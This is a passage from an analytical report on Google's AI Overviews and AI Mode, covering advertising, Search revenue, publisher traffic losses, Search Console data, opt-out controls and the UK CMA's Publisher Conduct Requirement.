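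Xu and colleagues recorded Google's ads and those on the websites it cited. Of the 7,583 results pages with an AI Overview in their study, only 164 (2.16%) had an ad labeled "Sponsored", and 39 of those had an ad above the summary. No ads appeared inside a summary, although Google does sell ads there. PPC Land reports that the analytics company Similarweb began tracking ads in AI Overviews in August.

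The 2.16% figure is a poor guide to Google's advertising in general, because only 158 of the 55,393 trending searches were in the shopping category, and they produced 23 summaries. Someone comparing mattresses or mortgage rates is much more valuable to advertisers than someone looking for last night's game score. Even in this sample, ads appeared on 3.9% of the summary pages about business and finance, compared with 1.5% of those about sports.

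Many of the cited websites also depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues checked the code of each page against a list that ad blockers use, and found display ads on 30,994 of the 61,212 links, or 50.6%. They counted Facebook, YouTube and similar sites as having no ads without examining them. Excluding those links raises the share to 59%.

Display ads were most common on pages cited for hobbies (63%) and sports (60%), and much rarer on those cited for health (28%). The researchers point out that sites with few ads may still lose money when fewer people visit, because many sell subscriptions or products.

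Xu and colleagues use the 50.6% and 2.16% figures to argue that a summary can keep a reader from visiting a website and seeing its ads, while Google's own ads stay on the results page. The first figure describes cited pages and the second describes search results, so the gap between them doesn't show that publishers depend more on ads than Google does.

Xu and colleagues' data are too limited to establish their conclusion that AI Overviews add to Google's ad space instead of replacing it. They base this on the ads and summaries occupying separate parts of the page, but they recorded Google's ads only on pages that had a summary, so they could not check whether pages without one had more ads. They also didn't measure clicks on ads. Agarwal and Sen's experiment was too small to rule out an effect on advertising.

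Google can also lose money when people stop visiting websites, because it sells many of the ads on them and shares the revenue with the owners. In the third quarter, the number of ads it showed on partner sites and apps fell 14% from a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The average price rose 14%, which made up for most of the fall. AI Overviews may have contributed to the decline, but Alphabet's filing doesn't measure their effect. The partner business is much smaller than Search, with first-quarter revenue of $7 billion compared with $60.4 billion.

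### New ads inside AI Mode

AI Mode has no ordinary results page to put ads on, so Google has had to find places for them in and around a conversation. It announced the first tests in September 2025 and introduced most of its formats in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Format |
|---|---|
| By early February | Ads below the AI answer, in testing |
| By early February | Direct Offers, a pilot that shows a retailer's exclusive offer to someone ready to buy |
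| 11 February | Shopping ads, formally introduced |
| April | Ads for retailers that sell the products AI Mode has recommended, in testing |
| May | Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers |
| May | Business Agent for Leads, a chatbot that answers potential customers using the advertiser's website |

As Schindler described the April format, AI Mode recommends a product without advertisers paying for the recommendation, and ads then show where to buy it. Users may find it hard to tell the unpaid recommendation from the ads.

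Advertisers can't specifically target or exclude AI Mode. To advertise there, according to PPC Land, they have to use one of two automated options, AI Max for Search or Performance Max, with text customization turned on. Traditionally, advertisers list the searches they want to appear for and write the ads themselves. With these options, Google's software selects the searches and can adapt the ad's wording. This suits AI Mode, where people write long questions that advertisers couldn't list in advance, but it gives advertisers less control over where their money goes and what their ads say.

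Google says advertisers do better with the two options. Schindler told investors in April that more than 30% of customers' Search spending went through them, and that these customers got more conversions (sales or other results they wanted) for the same money. The hotel company Hilton, for example, got a third more clicks for a fifth of the spending in its Europe, Middle East and Africa division.

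In an outside analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns, Smarter Ecommerce found that AI Max returned 35% less per dollar spent than traditional ways of matching ads to searches, PPC Land reports. The analysis came out in November 2025, five months before Google ended AI Max's beta test and said its performance had improved, so the gap may have narrowed. But Google chose its own examples, and one successful hotel campaign doesn't show what a typical advertiser can expect. Neither source measured ads in AI Mode separately.

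### Why lower earnings from AI Mode matter

On 28 October, Google disclosed that searches in AI Mode bring in less revenue than traditional ones, according to Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), a repost of a report by The Register. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that Google gave these lower earnings as one reason for slower growth in Search revenue.

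Alphabet's shares fell nearly 10%. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, put the loss in market value at $482 billion but noted that Google was still expanding ads in AI Mode. Investors also learned that day that Alphabet was spending more cash than it earned and that its net income had dropped 24%, largely because of losses on investments, so the fall in the share price is not a measure of AI Mode's problems.

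The lower earnings may have several causes. Many of the ad formats are new or still in testing. People may ask AI Mode questions that few advertisers want to pay for, and a conversation may leave less room for products. PPC Land reports that the research company Productrise found about 95% fewer shopping listings in AI Mode than in ordinary search for the same queries, although these were unpaid listings.

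AI Mode can earn less per search and still increase Google's revenue if people use it for questions they would not otherwise have asked. If an ordinary search earned 5 cents and an AI Mode search earned 3 cents, 100 AI Mode searches would bring in $3. If 40 of them replaced ordinary searches, Google would lose the $2 those searches would have earned and come out $1 ahead. If 80 did, it would lose $4 and come out $1 behind. Revenue would break even at 60, and profit at a lower number because AI Mode's answers cost more to produce. Google has not published the share of AI Mode searches that replace ordinary ones.

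### Whether Search revenue shows that AI answers pay

Google's executives link Search's growth to its AI features. In April, Pichai said AI Overviews were "driving overall Search growth", and in October he said AI investments were driving growth in queries (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). If AI answers also raised revenue noticeably, its growth might have picked up after the January 2026 changes.

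| Quarter | Search and other revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Currency effect on Alphabet's total growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October–December 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% | about +1 point |
| January–March 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% | about +3 points |
| April–June 2026 | about $63 billion | 17% | about +1 point (forecast) |
| July–September 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% | – |

The revenue for April to June is calculated from the 17% growth Pichai reported and the $54.2 billion Alphabet earned from Search in the same quarter of 2025.

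Exchange rates can explain why Search's growth rose from 17% to 19% in the first quarter after the switch. When the dollar weakens, Google's foreign revenue is worth more in dollars. If this affected Search as much as it affected Alphabet as a whole, Search's growth without the currency effect was about 16% in each of the first three quarters in the table, with no sign of a jump after 27 January.

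Schindler told investors in April that Search's strength "was not due to a single driver". Retail, finance and health advertisers had contributed most. Google had also made its ads more relevant and improved its automatic bidding, and it makes hundreds of changes to Search and its ads every quarter. Some of those changes use Gemini, so AI could be raising revenue through better ads even if the answers don't raise it.

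Slower growth in ad clicks caused the third-quarter slowdown. Rijo's figures from Alphabet's filing show that clicks on ads in Search and Google's other products rose 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% for the first nine months of the year, which implies growth of 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price per click rose 4% in both the quarter and the nine months. Pichai reported the fastest growth in search queries for five years in the same quarter.

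This could have happened because many of the additional queries were follow-ups and other questions that rarely lead to an ad click. Advertisers could also have cut back for unrelated reasons, and the click figures include Gmail, Maps and Google Play. But after this quarter, it is hard to treat growth in queries as evidence of revenue growth.

The best evidence for Google's position is that Search revenue growth was accelerating by the end of 2025, as AI Overviews and AI Mode spread, and revenue has kept growing since. AI answers have clearly not caused the collapse in ad revenue that might have followed if people stopped looking beyond the summary. But company-wide revenue can't show whether Google would have earned more or less without the AI features, because almost everyone who uses Google got them at about the same time.

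## How publishers and SEO specialists responded

The follow-up link drew more criticism than the new model did. Gemini 3 came under scrutiny mainly in early February, when, according to SE Ranking, specialists noticed a bug that hid sources in some summaries. Complaints about the link began before its release and returned each time Google extended it.

### Reactions to the follow-up link

Barry Schwartz, who founded Search Engine Roundtable, had disliked the design when Google tested it in October and December 2025. The day after the release, he wrote on the site that the design would "no doubt lead to less clicks to your website". He also objected to the screen that covers the results when someone taps "Show more". Google had found that searchers liked the design, but he thought the company had ignored the effect on the people who produce the content.

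The research company EMARKETER made a similar prediction in *Google expands AI Overviews, deepening zero-click search behavior*, warning of fewer "escape hatches" to the open web. Search Engine Journal was calmer, describing the link as the latest of many updates that make it easier to stay within Google's AI answers. It advised site owners to watch whether the new model cited different pages. None of these writers had traffic data yet.

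Opinions were more divided in May, when Google brought follow-up questions to desktop. Brooker (2026) collected several in *What Google’s expanded AI features mean for publishers*, written for the trade publication Press Gazette. Jibon Kumar Jith, an SEO manager, called the follow-up "the real trap", because ordinary search would handle the first question but the second would start a "zero-click loop". Steve Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers, described the wider update as "one more nail in the coffin" for those still relying on broad searches.

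Lily Ray thought many businesses could "breathe a small sigh of relief" because Google had not made AI Mode the default. She still expected the new features to reduce unpaid traffic to all sites, though shops and local businesses might sell more to the visitors they still got. She predicted that AI Mode would become the default once it could earn as much from ads as ordinary search.

Barry Adams, an SEO consultant for news sites, expected "maybe a little bit more traffic loss" than AI Overviews had already caused. He argued that people search on impulse and few would adopt more elaborate features. He also expected Google to keep showing ordinary results for news, since reporters have to cover an event before AI can summarize it. AI Mode's small share of visits in the Datos panel fits his view, though only for desktop computers.

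The third round of responses came in August, when some summaries began to open at full length with the question box showing. The SEO specialist Chris Long, who spotted the change, wrote that this was how Google "continues to push AI Mode as the default search experience". Search Engine Roundtable objected that the longer summaries moved the ordinary results far down the page.

Some of the harshest statements in circulation predate the switch and concern AI Mode or AI Overviews in general. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for US publishers, accused Google of taking content by force and called this "the definition of theft" in a 2025 statement quoted by 9to5Google, months before Google tested the follow-up link. Time and The Next Web quoted Ray in May 2026 on AI Mode's potential "devastating impact on the internet", but Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, traced the remark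 to a 2025 magazine article.

### The next question stays with Google

A reader who still has a question after reading an AI Overview is one a website could hope to attract. Before Google linked follow-up questions to AI Mode, that reader might have scrolled down to the results or searched again, and either would have shown a list of websites. The follow-up box adds a third option at the moment when a visit to a website was most likely. This argument concerns the most interested readers, so it doesn't depend on how many people click in AI Mode overall.

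Google's first answer is that the link is optional. A spokesperson told Brooker that standard searches would still return a results page with blue links and that people "can choose to follow up in AI Mode". That is accurate, but it doesn't cover what happens to websites when people choose AI Mode.

The second answer is that AI leads people to ask more questions, and more varied ones, giving them new chances to visit sites. Jonathon Heard, the Google insurance executive who had wrongly described how Search would route questions, told the same London audience in November 2025 that users were "clicking more and more and more" because AI made them more inquisitive (Search Engine Land). Google has published no figures showing that the extra questions bring sites more visits than the follow-ups take away.

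On 17 July 2026, Google's Nick Fox wrote that AI features alone were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. PPC Land (2026) says the post drew pointed replies from publishers, and Search Engine Journal noted that Google gave no baseline or method for the number. Google handles about 96 billion searches a week, so two billion clicks would be about two for every 100 searches. In the experiment that hid AI summaries from some people, those who saw them made about 12 fewer clicks per 100 searches, even counting clicks on links inside the summaries. Fox's statement can therefore be true even if websites lose far more visits to AI answers than they gain from them.

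Google's other total, "billions of clicks" a day from Search as a whole, is just as hard to use because it would still be true if clicks had fallen from eight billion a day to four billion. Reid gave the total in August 2025, and Google repeated it in May and July 2026.

### Pages that Google uses without sending a visit

A gardening site pays someone to test weed treatments and recovers the cost from ads, subscriptions or sales when readers visit. If an AI Overview includes the result and the reader stays on Google, the site earns nothing from an answer it helped pay for. Publishers also say Google could have less to summarize, because sites that can't cover their costs will publish less.

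Google replies that its answers include prominent links, and it has kept changing them. In February 2026 it added preview cards that appear when a desktop user points at a link in an AI answer, along with more noticeable link icons. Robby Stein had earlier called showing more links within the text Google's "north star" for AI search, and Ray was "REALLY hoping" that the cards would stay, according to Search Engine Journal. In May, Google announced five more changes, including a "Further Exploration" section of links and labels for subscriptions, as reported in The Next Web's *Google’s AI Overviews killed 58 per cent of publisher clicks* (2026). (The headline is wrong, because Ahrefs' 58% applies only to the top result.)

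The closest thing to evidence that these changes increase clicks comes from Preferred Sources, which lets people pick sites they want to see more often. Google extended it to AI answers on 27 May and reported that links with the Preferred Sources badge had twice the click-through rate, according to PPC Land. But people choose sites they already like, and would probably click on them more often even without a badge. Google has not published a comparison of click-through rates before and after the other changes.

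Google also says that the remaining visits are worth more. In December 2025, Danny Sullivan, its former liaison to website owners, encouraged owners to measure the "full value" of visits instead of counting them. Semrush offers some support for Google's claim. It found in June 2025 that visitors from AI search were 4.4 times as likely as ordinary search visitors to become customers or complete another goal (PPC Land (2026)). Even so, a site that keeps only a tenth of its visitors is worse off, even if each is worth 4.4 times as much. A news site funded by display ads may gain nothing from a reader's readiness to buy. The experiment found no sign that the visits AI Overviews removed were of lower quality than the rest.

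### Publishers' pages beside AI Mode in Chrome

On 16 April 2026, Google changed AI Mode on desktop Chrome in the United States so that links open next to AI Mode in the same tab instead of in a new one. The user can keep asking questions while AI Mode draws on the open page and the rest of the web. In one of Google's examples, a shopper opens a retailer's page for a coffee maker and asks AI Mode how easy the machine is to clean.

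Glenn Gabe was not sure publishers would be "thrilled" to share the window. Harley Helmer, who leads an SEO team, asked how anyone was supposed to design a site for that screen width. Liam Hauck, who works on SEO for travel brands, expected more clicks because people could look at a site without leaving their search. PPC Land (2026) reports all three reactions.

Two days later, the media analyst Thomas Baekdal objected that Chrome was ignoring rules it normally enforces and that publishers had no technical way to stop their pages from being shown beside AI Mode. A site can send a browser two instructions, X-Frame-Options and frame-ancestors, that forbid other websites from displaying its pages inside their own. They protect users from clickjacking, in which a hostile site tricks people into clicking on a hidden page. They also stop other companies from wrapping a publisher's work in their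 own branding, which was common in the early 2000s. According to PPC Land, Google's demonstration showed the appliance maker SharkNinja's site beside AI Mode, although that site sends both instructions. Baekdal's own site and google.com each send one of them.

Stein replied in a statement that The Decoder added to *Google finds new ways to keep you from ever visiting a website*: "You're still visiting the website, and it still registers as a page view." He said Google built the feature to help people go deeper into the web while keeping their context.

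The reply addresses the worry about traffic but not the one about the instructions. Google had not commented on the instructions when PPC Land published its article. They apply when one web page embeds another. A browser can also show two independent pages side by side, which breaks no rule because neither page is inside the other. Baekdal is right about the instructions only if Chrome embeds the page, and neither he nor Google published enough detail to show whether it does.

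The commercial complaint is valid either way, because a page view records that the page loaded, not that anyone read it. The Decoder argued that readers who can question AI Mode about an article are less likely to scroll, click further or see the ads. Site owners could test this by comparing how long these visits last with how long others do, if their analytics software can tell them apart.

### What site owners could see

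Until May 2025, a bug made many clicks from AI Mode look as if the visitor had typed the site's address. Google fixed the bug and began counting AI Mode in Search Console on 17 June 2025, but added the numbers to the existing web search totals. PPC Land reports that isolating AI traffic was nearly impossible for a year after that.

| Date | What Search Console showed about AI answers |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | AI Mode clicks and impressions, merged into web search totals |
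| 3 June 2026 | A separate report of impressions, for some sites |
| August 2026 | The same report, for many more sites |
| 1 December 2026 | Clicks, click-through rates, grouped queries and share of impressions |

The merging mattered because it could hide a loss of readers in ordinary search. In an invented example, a site gets 3,000 clicks from 100,000 impressions one year and 3,000 clicks from 160,000 impressions the next, with AI Mode adding the extra 60,000. The site's ordinary listings may still have supplied all 3,000 clicks, or they may have supplied only 2,600 and AI Mode the other 400. The report would look the same in both cases.

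In November 2025, Simon Schnieders, the London panel's moderator, asked Heard about separate figures, and Heard replied that Google was "looking at it". A spokesperson then told Search Engine Land that nothing was coming. Seven months later, Google released the first separate report and said it was working with site owners on further metrics. In *Google Has Announced They Will be Adding GenerativeAI Performance Reports* (2026), SEO consultant Joe Youngblood called the report a major step forward but listed what it lacked, including clicks, the fan-out searches and whether an answer described a brand favorably.

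The SEO specialist Suganthan credited the UK's competition regulator, whose order also required Google to provide clicks and click-through rates by December. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google still had nothing to announce on 2 November. Google released the click data worldwide on 1 December, two days before the main obligations took effect. The timing suggests that the order at least set the release date, and Google was able to produce figures that publishers had been requesting for years.

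The figures still need careful reading. If a summary links to two pages of a gardening site, the report's chart counts one impression for the site, but its table counts one for each page, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. Google also treats every follow-up question in AI Mode as a new search (askstudies' *Google AI Mode traffic data comes to Search Console* (2025)). If the gardener's question about dogs brings up only veterinary sites, the gardening site therefore has no record that its page was part of the conversation that led to them.

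Google also groups the searches into topics instead of listing them. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google argues many searches are unique and could compromise people's privacy. Wilson-Beales sees a bigger gap for news publishers, because some AI Overviews contain a Top Stories box of headlines and Google has not explained whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, a good click-through rate may be a poor measure of how often people open the sources cited in the summary itself.

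Unlike Wilson-Beales, Sanchez (2026) found in *Search Console AI Clicks* that most of the small-business sites checked had higher click-through rates in AI features than in regular search. Both used sites they happened to have access to, but the difference could be real, since someone looking for a plumber has to contact one, while someone reading about the news may be satisfied with a summary.

### Publishers' figures for their losses

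Without click data, publishers and the companies that serve them had to estimate their losses in other ways. Index Exchange, a marketplace where publishers sell advertising space, found that 69% of its publishers had fewer ad opportunities in 2025 than in 2024, with an average decline of 14%, PPC Land reports. An ad opportunity arises when a page with space for an ad loads, so fewer visits mean fewer opportunities. But the number also falls if a publisher puts fewer ads on each page or sells more of them elsewhere, and the company's figures don't distinguish visits that came from Google from other visits.

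The IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, gave much higher estimates in June 2025. It estimated that AI summaries reduce traffic by 20% to 60% on average and by up to 90% for niche sites, with about $2 billion a year in lost ad revenue (PPC Land). It published these numbers with a proposal for how AI companies could pay publishers, which gave it a reason to stress the damage. The estimates did not come from a survey with a known group of respondents.

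The median fall in the Digital Content Next survey was smaller, at 10%. The survey covers that association's members, mostly large media companies, and relies on what they chose to report. All three sets of figures describe 2025, so none can include the effect of the follow-up link. They also don't show how much traffic publishers lost for other reasons, such as readers moving to chatbots or social media.

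### What specialists changed in their work

SEO specialists used to judge their work mainly by a page's position in the results and the clicks it received. Many now also track how often AI answers cite a site. Publishers pay for tools that send a fixed set of questions to several AI assistants and record which sites appear. Wilson-Beales expects the new Search Console data to put pressure on tools that mainly estimate visibility in Google, because publishers can compare those estimates with recorded impressions. If the two disagree, the reason may be that the tool uses questions few people ask. The tools can't yet collect the new data automatically, so publishers have to export it by hand.

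When the report showed only impressions, Suganthan suggested comparing them with the ordinary search figures to find pages that appear often in AI answers, then checking which of those still earn clicks. Now that clicks are available, Wilson-Beales recommends comparing each section of a site with its own overall click-through rate. On two sites he examined, recent articles did better than old ones in both AI features and ordinary search.

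Another new practice is to plan content around query fan-out. If Google answers the lawn question by also searching for weed prevention and chemical-free methods, a site that covers those subjects has more chances of being cited. The day after the January switch, Search Engine Roundtable (2026) included a Seer Interactive article on using fan-outs in AI search strategy in its reading list.

Google accepts this only up to a point. *A new resource for optimizing for generative AI in Google Search* introduced a guide in May 2026 that warns against creating a separate page for every fan-out search. Doing so mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers breaks Google's spam policy. A thorough lawn guide with a section on prevention is fine, but forty thin pages on slightly different weed questions could get the site penalized.

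The guide also lists popular techniques that site owners can ignore, including llms.txt (a file that describes a site for AI systems), "chunking" (breaking text into small pieces for AI to read), and rewriting pages in a style meant for AI. In a post collected by Search Engine Roundtable, Gabe called this part "so so good". Search Engine Journal wrote that anyone selling such techniques as the path to AI Overview citations had been wrong for 18 months.

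Google says Search doesn't use llms.txt. In June, it added that the file neither helps nor harms a site's visibility and that owners may keep it for other services, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Google says only that chunking and rewriting aren't necessary, and concedes that shorter pages sometimes work well. PPC Land, which dates the guidance to July, summarizes it as saying that all three techniques do nothing, which is fair only for llms.txt. Google is the best authority on which files its software reads, but it has published no tests of whether clearer or shorter passages get more citations. It also has an interest in discouraging people from trying to influence its answers.

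Google instead recommends "non-commodity" content, meaning work that offers something a summary of common knowledge can't. It contrasts a list of seven tips for first-time home buyers, its example of commodity content, with a homeowner's account of skipping the inspection and looking inside the sewer line. Adams, speaking for publishers' interests, gave Brooker much the same advice. He said publishers should stop trying to attract traffic by producing more articles of a type that AI Overviews already replace.

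## How websites can refuse, and what regulators have required

Google has offered a setting that keeps a website's content out of its AI summaries, but not out of ordinary search results, only since June 2026. A gardening site that pays for tests of weed treatments, for example, might use it to keep its findings out of the summaries. Google's older controls serve other purposes, and a site that used them to leave AI Overviews also limited how it appeared in ordinary results.

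### What each control stops

| Control | Ordinary results | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training of Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| noindex | Removes the page | Removes the page | No stated effect |
| nosnippet | Keeps the link, removes the extract | Stops direct use of the page's text | No stated effect |
| max-snippet | Shortens the extract | Limits how much text Google can use directly | No stated effect |
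| Google-Extended | No effect | No effect | Stops future use |
| Search generative AI control (2026) | No effect on ranking | Removes the site's links and content | No effect |

The first three are instructions that an owner puts in a page's code or that the server sends with the page. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* explains that max-snippet sets a maximum number of characters, so a value of 20 leaves room for three or four words. The limit doesn't apply to text that the publisher has licensed to Google separately.

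Owners can easily cancel noindex by accident if they also block the page in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not fetch. Google then never reads the noindex instruction, so the page may stay in the results.

Website owners can list Google-Extended in robots.txt, for the whole site or for particular directories, to tell Google not to train Gemini models on their content or use it for grounding in the Gemini app or the Vertex AI cloud service. This does not cover AI Overviews. In guidance quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google tells owners to use other controls for what appears in Search.

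### The choice before 2026

Before 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews only by using nosnippet or noindex. With nosnippet, the lawn guide stayed in the results but showed only a title and link, while its competitors each had a line or two of text. Noindex removed it from the results. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* slightly overstates the problem in writing that a page could not leave the AI features without leaving Search. Nosnippet kept the link, though few sites that depend on search traffic would choose to look worse than their competitors.

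The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed to end this on 28 January 2026, the day after Gemini 3 became the default in AI Overviews. The same day, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring updates" that would let sites opt out of AI features specifically. Google began testing the opt-out with UK sites in the first week of June, as the CMA made its proposal binding.

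### How the switch works

Google includes every site by default, but owners can opt out in Search Console. If the gardening site opts out, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews and AI Mode and stops using its pages to write the answers. The same applies to the AI features in Discover, Google's personalized feed of articles. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, opting out doesn't affect ranking elsewhere in Search, and most content disappears from the AI features within a day or two of the change going live.

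Google started honoring the setting on 17 June, and an SEO director noticed it on a US account in July. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's note that the setting had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August. It therefore works outside the UK, although only the UK requires Google to offer it.

The setting applies to a Search Console "property", which can be a domain, a subdomain or a single directory. A directory inherits the setting of the site above it unless the owner chooses a different one. The gardening site could therefore exclude everything under /tests/ and leave its general advice available to AI Overviews. It can't yet exclude an individual page.

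A site also can't accept AI Overviews but refuse AI Mode, or keep its link in a summary while withholding its text. The opt-out switch doesn't stop training, so a site that wants to refuse that too has to set Google-Extended. Even then, Google keeps what its models have already learned from the site and may still use its pages to help Search understand language.

News publishers that opt out of AI Overviews may also lose headlines in Google's Top Stories box, which sometimes appears inside an AI Overview. John Shehata, chief executive of NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, thinks this is likely, but Google has not confirmed it. NewzDash found the box only inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the US trending news results that had a Top Stories box, and in 17.46% of those in the UK. It published neither its sample sizes nor its dates, so the percentages are only a rough guide to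 what a publisher might lose.

### The UK requirement

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose rules on its conduct in that activity. The CMA gave Google that status in general search on 10 October 2025. It imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement, its first such rule for Google, on 3 June 2026.

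Any such rule must serve one of three objectives in the Act and belong to one of the types the Act permits. The CMA relied on two of the objectives, "fair dealing" and "trust and transparency". One permitted type lets the CMA stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its AI features alongside its search engine.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out what Google must do:

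- Give publishers effective ways to keep their content out of both the training and the grounding of its AI, inside Search and outside it.
- Let them withhold content from grounding in Search by directory and, from a later date, by page.
- Not get around a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere.
- Explain how it uses publishers' content and what each control covers.
- Give publishers clear and detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features.
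- Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them.
- Not penalize a site for refusing, for example by ranking it lower.

"Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, including both the gardening site and newspapers. The duties apply to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA chose this scope partly to give a British site and a foreign competitor the same options. If only one could refuse, the other might pick up its traffic.

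### The CMA's reasons and Google's objections

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, lists three problems. Publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their content, too little information about that use, and unreliable credit for it. The CMA expected the rule to help publishers negotiate payment and keep the traffic they depend on. It also expected users to check answers more easily and rival AI companies to compete on more equal terms. It called the benefits "potentially very large" but admitted that it could not state them precisely.

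Google opposed page-level controls, arguing that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly at great cost. The CMA saw no evidence of this and pointed out that Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes. Google later confirmed that the controls were feasible if it had nine months to build them.

Google also objected to letting publishers refuse fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. It warned that this could make it worse at judging how relevant the withheld pages were to a search. The CMA included fine-tuning anyway, because Google could otherwise have used it to draw on content that publishers had withheld from grounding. Google then said it didn't expect to need an additional control.

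The CMA sided with Google on other points. It had suggested that Google should credit every source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but dropped the phrase after Google warned that it would have to show dozens of weak sources. It also dropped a request for figures on how factual the answers are, reasoning that users couldn't compare them with other companies' figures if only Google had to publish them. Google must still explain how it measures accuracy, but outside tests such as Oumi's can't be checked against an official figure.

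The CMA did not grant publishers' biggest request, which was for Google to use separate crawlers for Search and AI. Googlebot now collects pages for both, so a site that blocks it blocks both uses. With separate crawlers, a site could allow one and block the other, and could see for itself which had visited. The CMA judged this about as effective as better controls but more expensive. Publishers replied that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA answered that the others are much smaller, citing an estimate that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025 and Google's image crawler made 3.3%.

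The publishers' strongest argument is that a site using the switch must trust Google to respect it internally, whereas the site could check its own server records to see whether a blocked crawler had visited. The CMA answered that Google could still pass pages from one system to another after collecting them, so someone would have to inspect its systems either way.

### What took effect on 3 December 2026

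Every duty came into force on 3 December, six months after the notice, except page-level control, which follows on 3 March 2027. The requirement runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

Site owners saw little change that day, because Google had already released the switch in the summer and added click figures on 1 December, as Southern reported. The legal position changed more, because a binding rule now forbids Google from withdrawing the switch for answers shown in the UK or punishing a site for using it. Elsewhere, Google still offers the switch voluntarily.

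The CMA also expects Google to label visits so that a site's own software can identify which readers came from an AI feature and which came from the rest of Search. Google had argued that publishers could already judge the quality of these visits with existing tools, but the CMA disagreed. The labels would be more useful than click counts for testing Google's claim that AI features send better visitors, because a site could compare how long each group stays and how often it buys.

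Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year and then annually if the CMA is satisfied. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided against one, but it can still commission an expert report or open an investigation if it suspects a breach.

### The European investigation and the US lawsuits

The European Commission opened a competition investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or letting them refuse and still keep their place in Search. Google replied that the complaint behind the case risked holding back innovation in a competitive market. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says the investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, and suggests that the new switch might help Google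 with regulators.

The case was still open when the CMA published its decision in June, and the CMA said it would take account of developments in the case. Google has since released the opt-out switch worldwide, which resolves much of the complaint that sites could not refuse, but it does not address payment or the years when sites had no such choice.

Two US companies sued Google over a similar complaint before the switch existed. Chegg, an online education company, sued in February 2025, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, followed in September. Both argued that Google uses its search monopoly to make websites supply material for AI answers in return for a place in the results, and that the answers keep readers from visiting those websites. Google called Penske's claims meritless and said that AI Overviews lead people to search more and send visits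 to a wider range of sites.

Google's reply doesn't rule out the loss that Penske described, because a greater variety of sites can get visits while total visits fall. In the experiment that hid AI Overviews, showing them cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. But to win, Chegg and Penske must also show that Google broke competition law in causing the loss. The opt-out switch makes it harder to argue that sites are still forced to take part, but it can't settle claims about earlier harm.

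### Why one site's refusal may achieve little

If the gardening site excludes itself, Google can still write the lawn summary from other sites. Google warns owners on its help page that material from elsewhere "may appear similar to yours". The summary still appears above the results and answers the question, but it no longer links to the gardening site.

Suppose ten equally popular gardening sites share all the clicks from 1,000 searches, and Google keeps showing a summary as long as at least one site allows it. The searches produce 610 clicks without a summary and 380 with one, of which 350 go to ordinary results and 30 to links in the summary. The two totals match the rates in the experiment, but the other numbers are invented.

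| Sites that refuse | Clicks for each site that refuses | Clicks for each site that stays |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 38 |
| One | 35 | 38.3 |
| Nine | 35 | 65 |
| All ten | 61 | – |

Each of the ten sites would gain 23 clicks if they all refused, but any one site does better by staying in the summary, whatever the others do. A site that refuses alone loses three clicks. If the other nine have refused, the last site gets all 65 clicks from the summary's links and would lose four by refusing too.

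In a real search, Google can also draw on YouTube, Reddit and Wikipedia, so the summary might still appear even if all ten gardening sites refused. But some readers who can no longer click a site's link in the summary may click its ordinary listing. If the lone site gained more than three clicks this way, it would benefit from refusing even if no other site did. Refusal also has more effect when the material is hard to replace. Many sites can explain how to pull weeds, but perhaps only one has tested twelve weedkillers on the same lawn. Once another site reports the results, though, Google can draw on that site instead.

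Some publishers raised the same problem with the CMA, saying that AI Overviews are so prominent that they would not feel able to opt out. They asked the regulator to move straight to rules on payment. Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, a former Google engineer, argued that an opt-out would be ineffective and proposed mandatory licensing instead. The CMA still held that the right to refuse will strengthen publishers in negotiations. It has since told a parliamentary committee that it will monitor what publishers are paid and that further measures could include "work on payment for content if needed" (CMA).

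Payments from Google could also leave fewer sites free to refuse. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported for Press Gazette in July that new deals with Google prevent some publishers from opting out. The CMA plans to treat deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that its rule is working. Fair payment would be such a sign, unless the deal mainly pays the publisher to give up its right to refuse.

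### How many sites have refused

Google has not said how many sites have used the switch. The clearest published result comes from the single site whose test Southern described in November. The site estimated that AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. To make up for losing those, clicks on its ordinary listings, the other 79%, would have to rise by about 27%. Clicks on those listings may have risen, but a single before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the switch from changes in ranking or in what people searched for.

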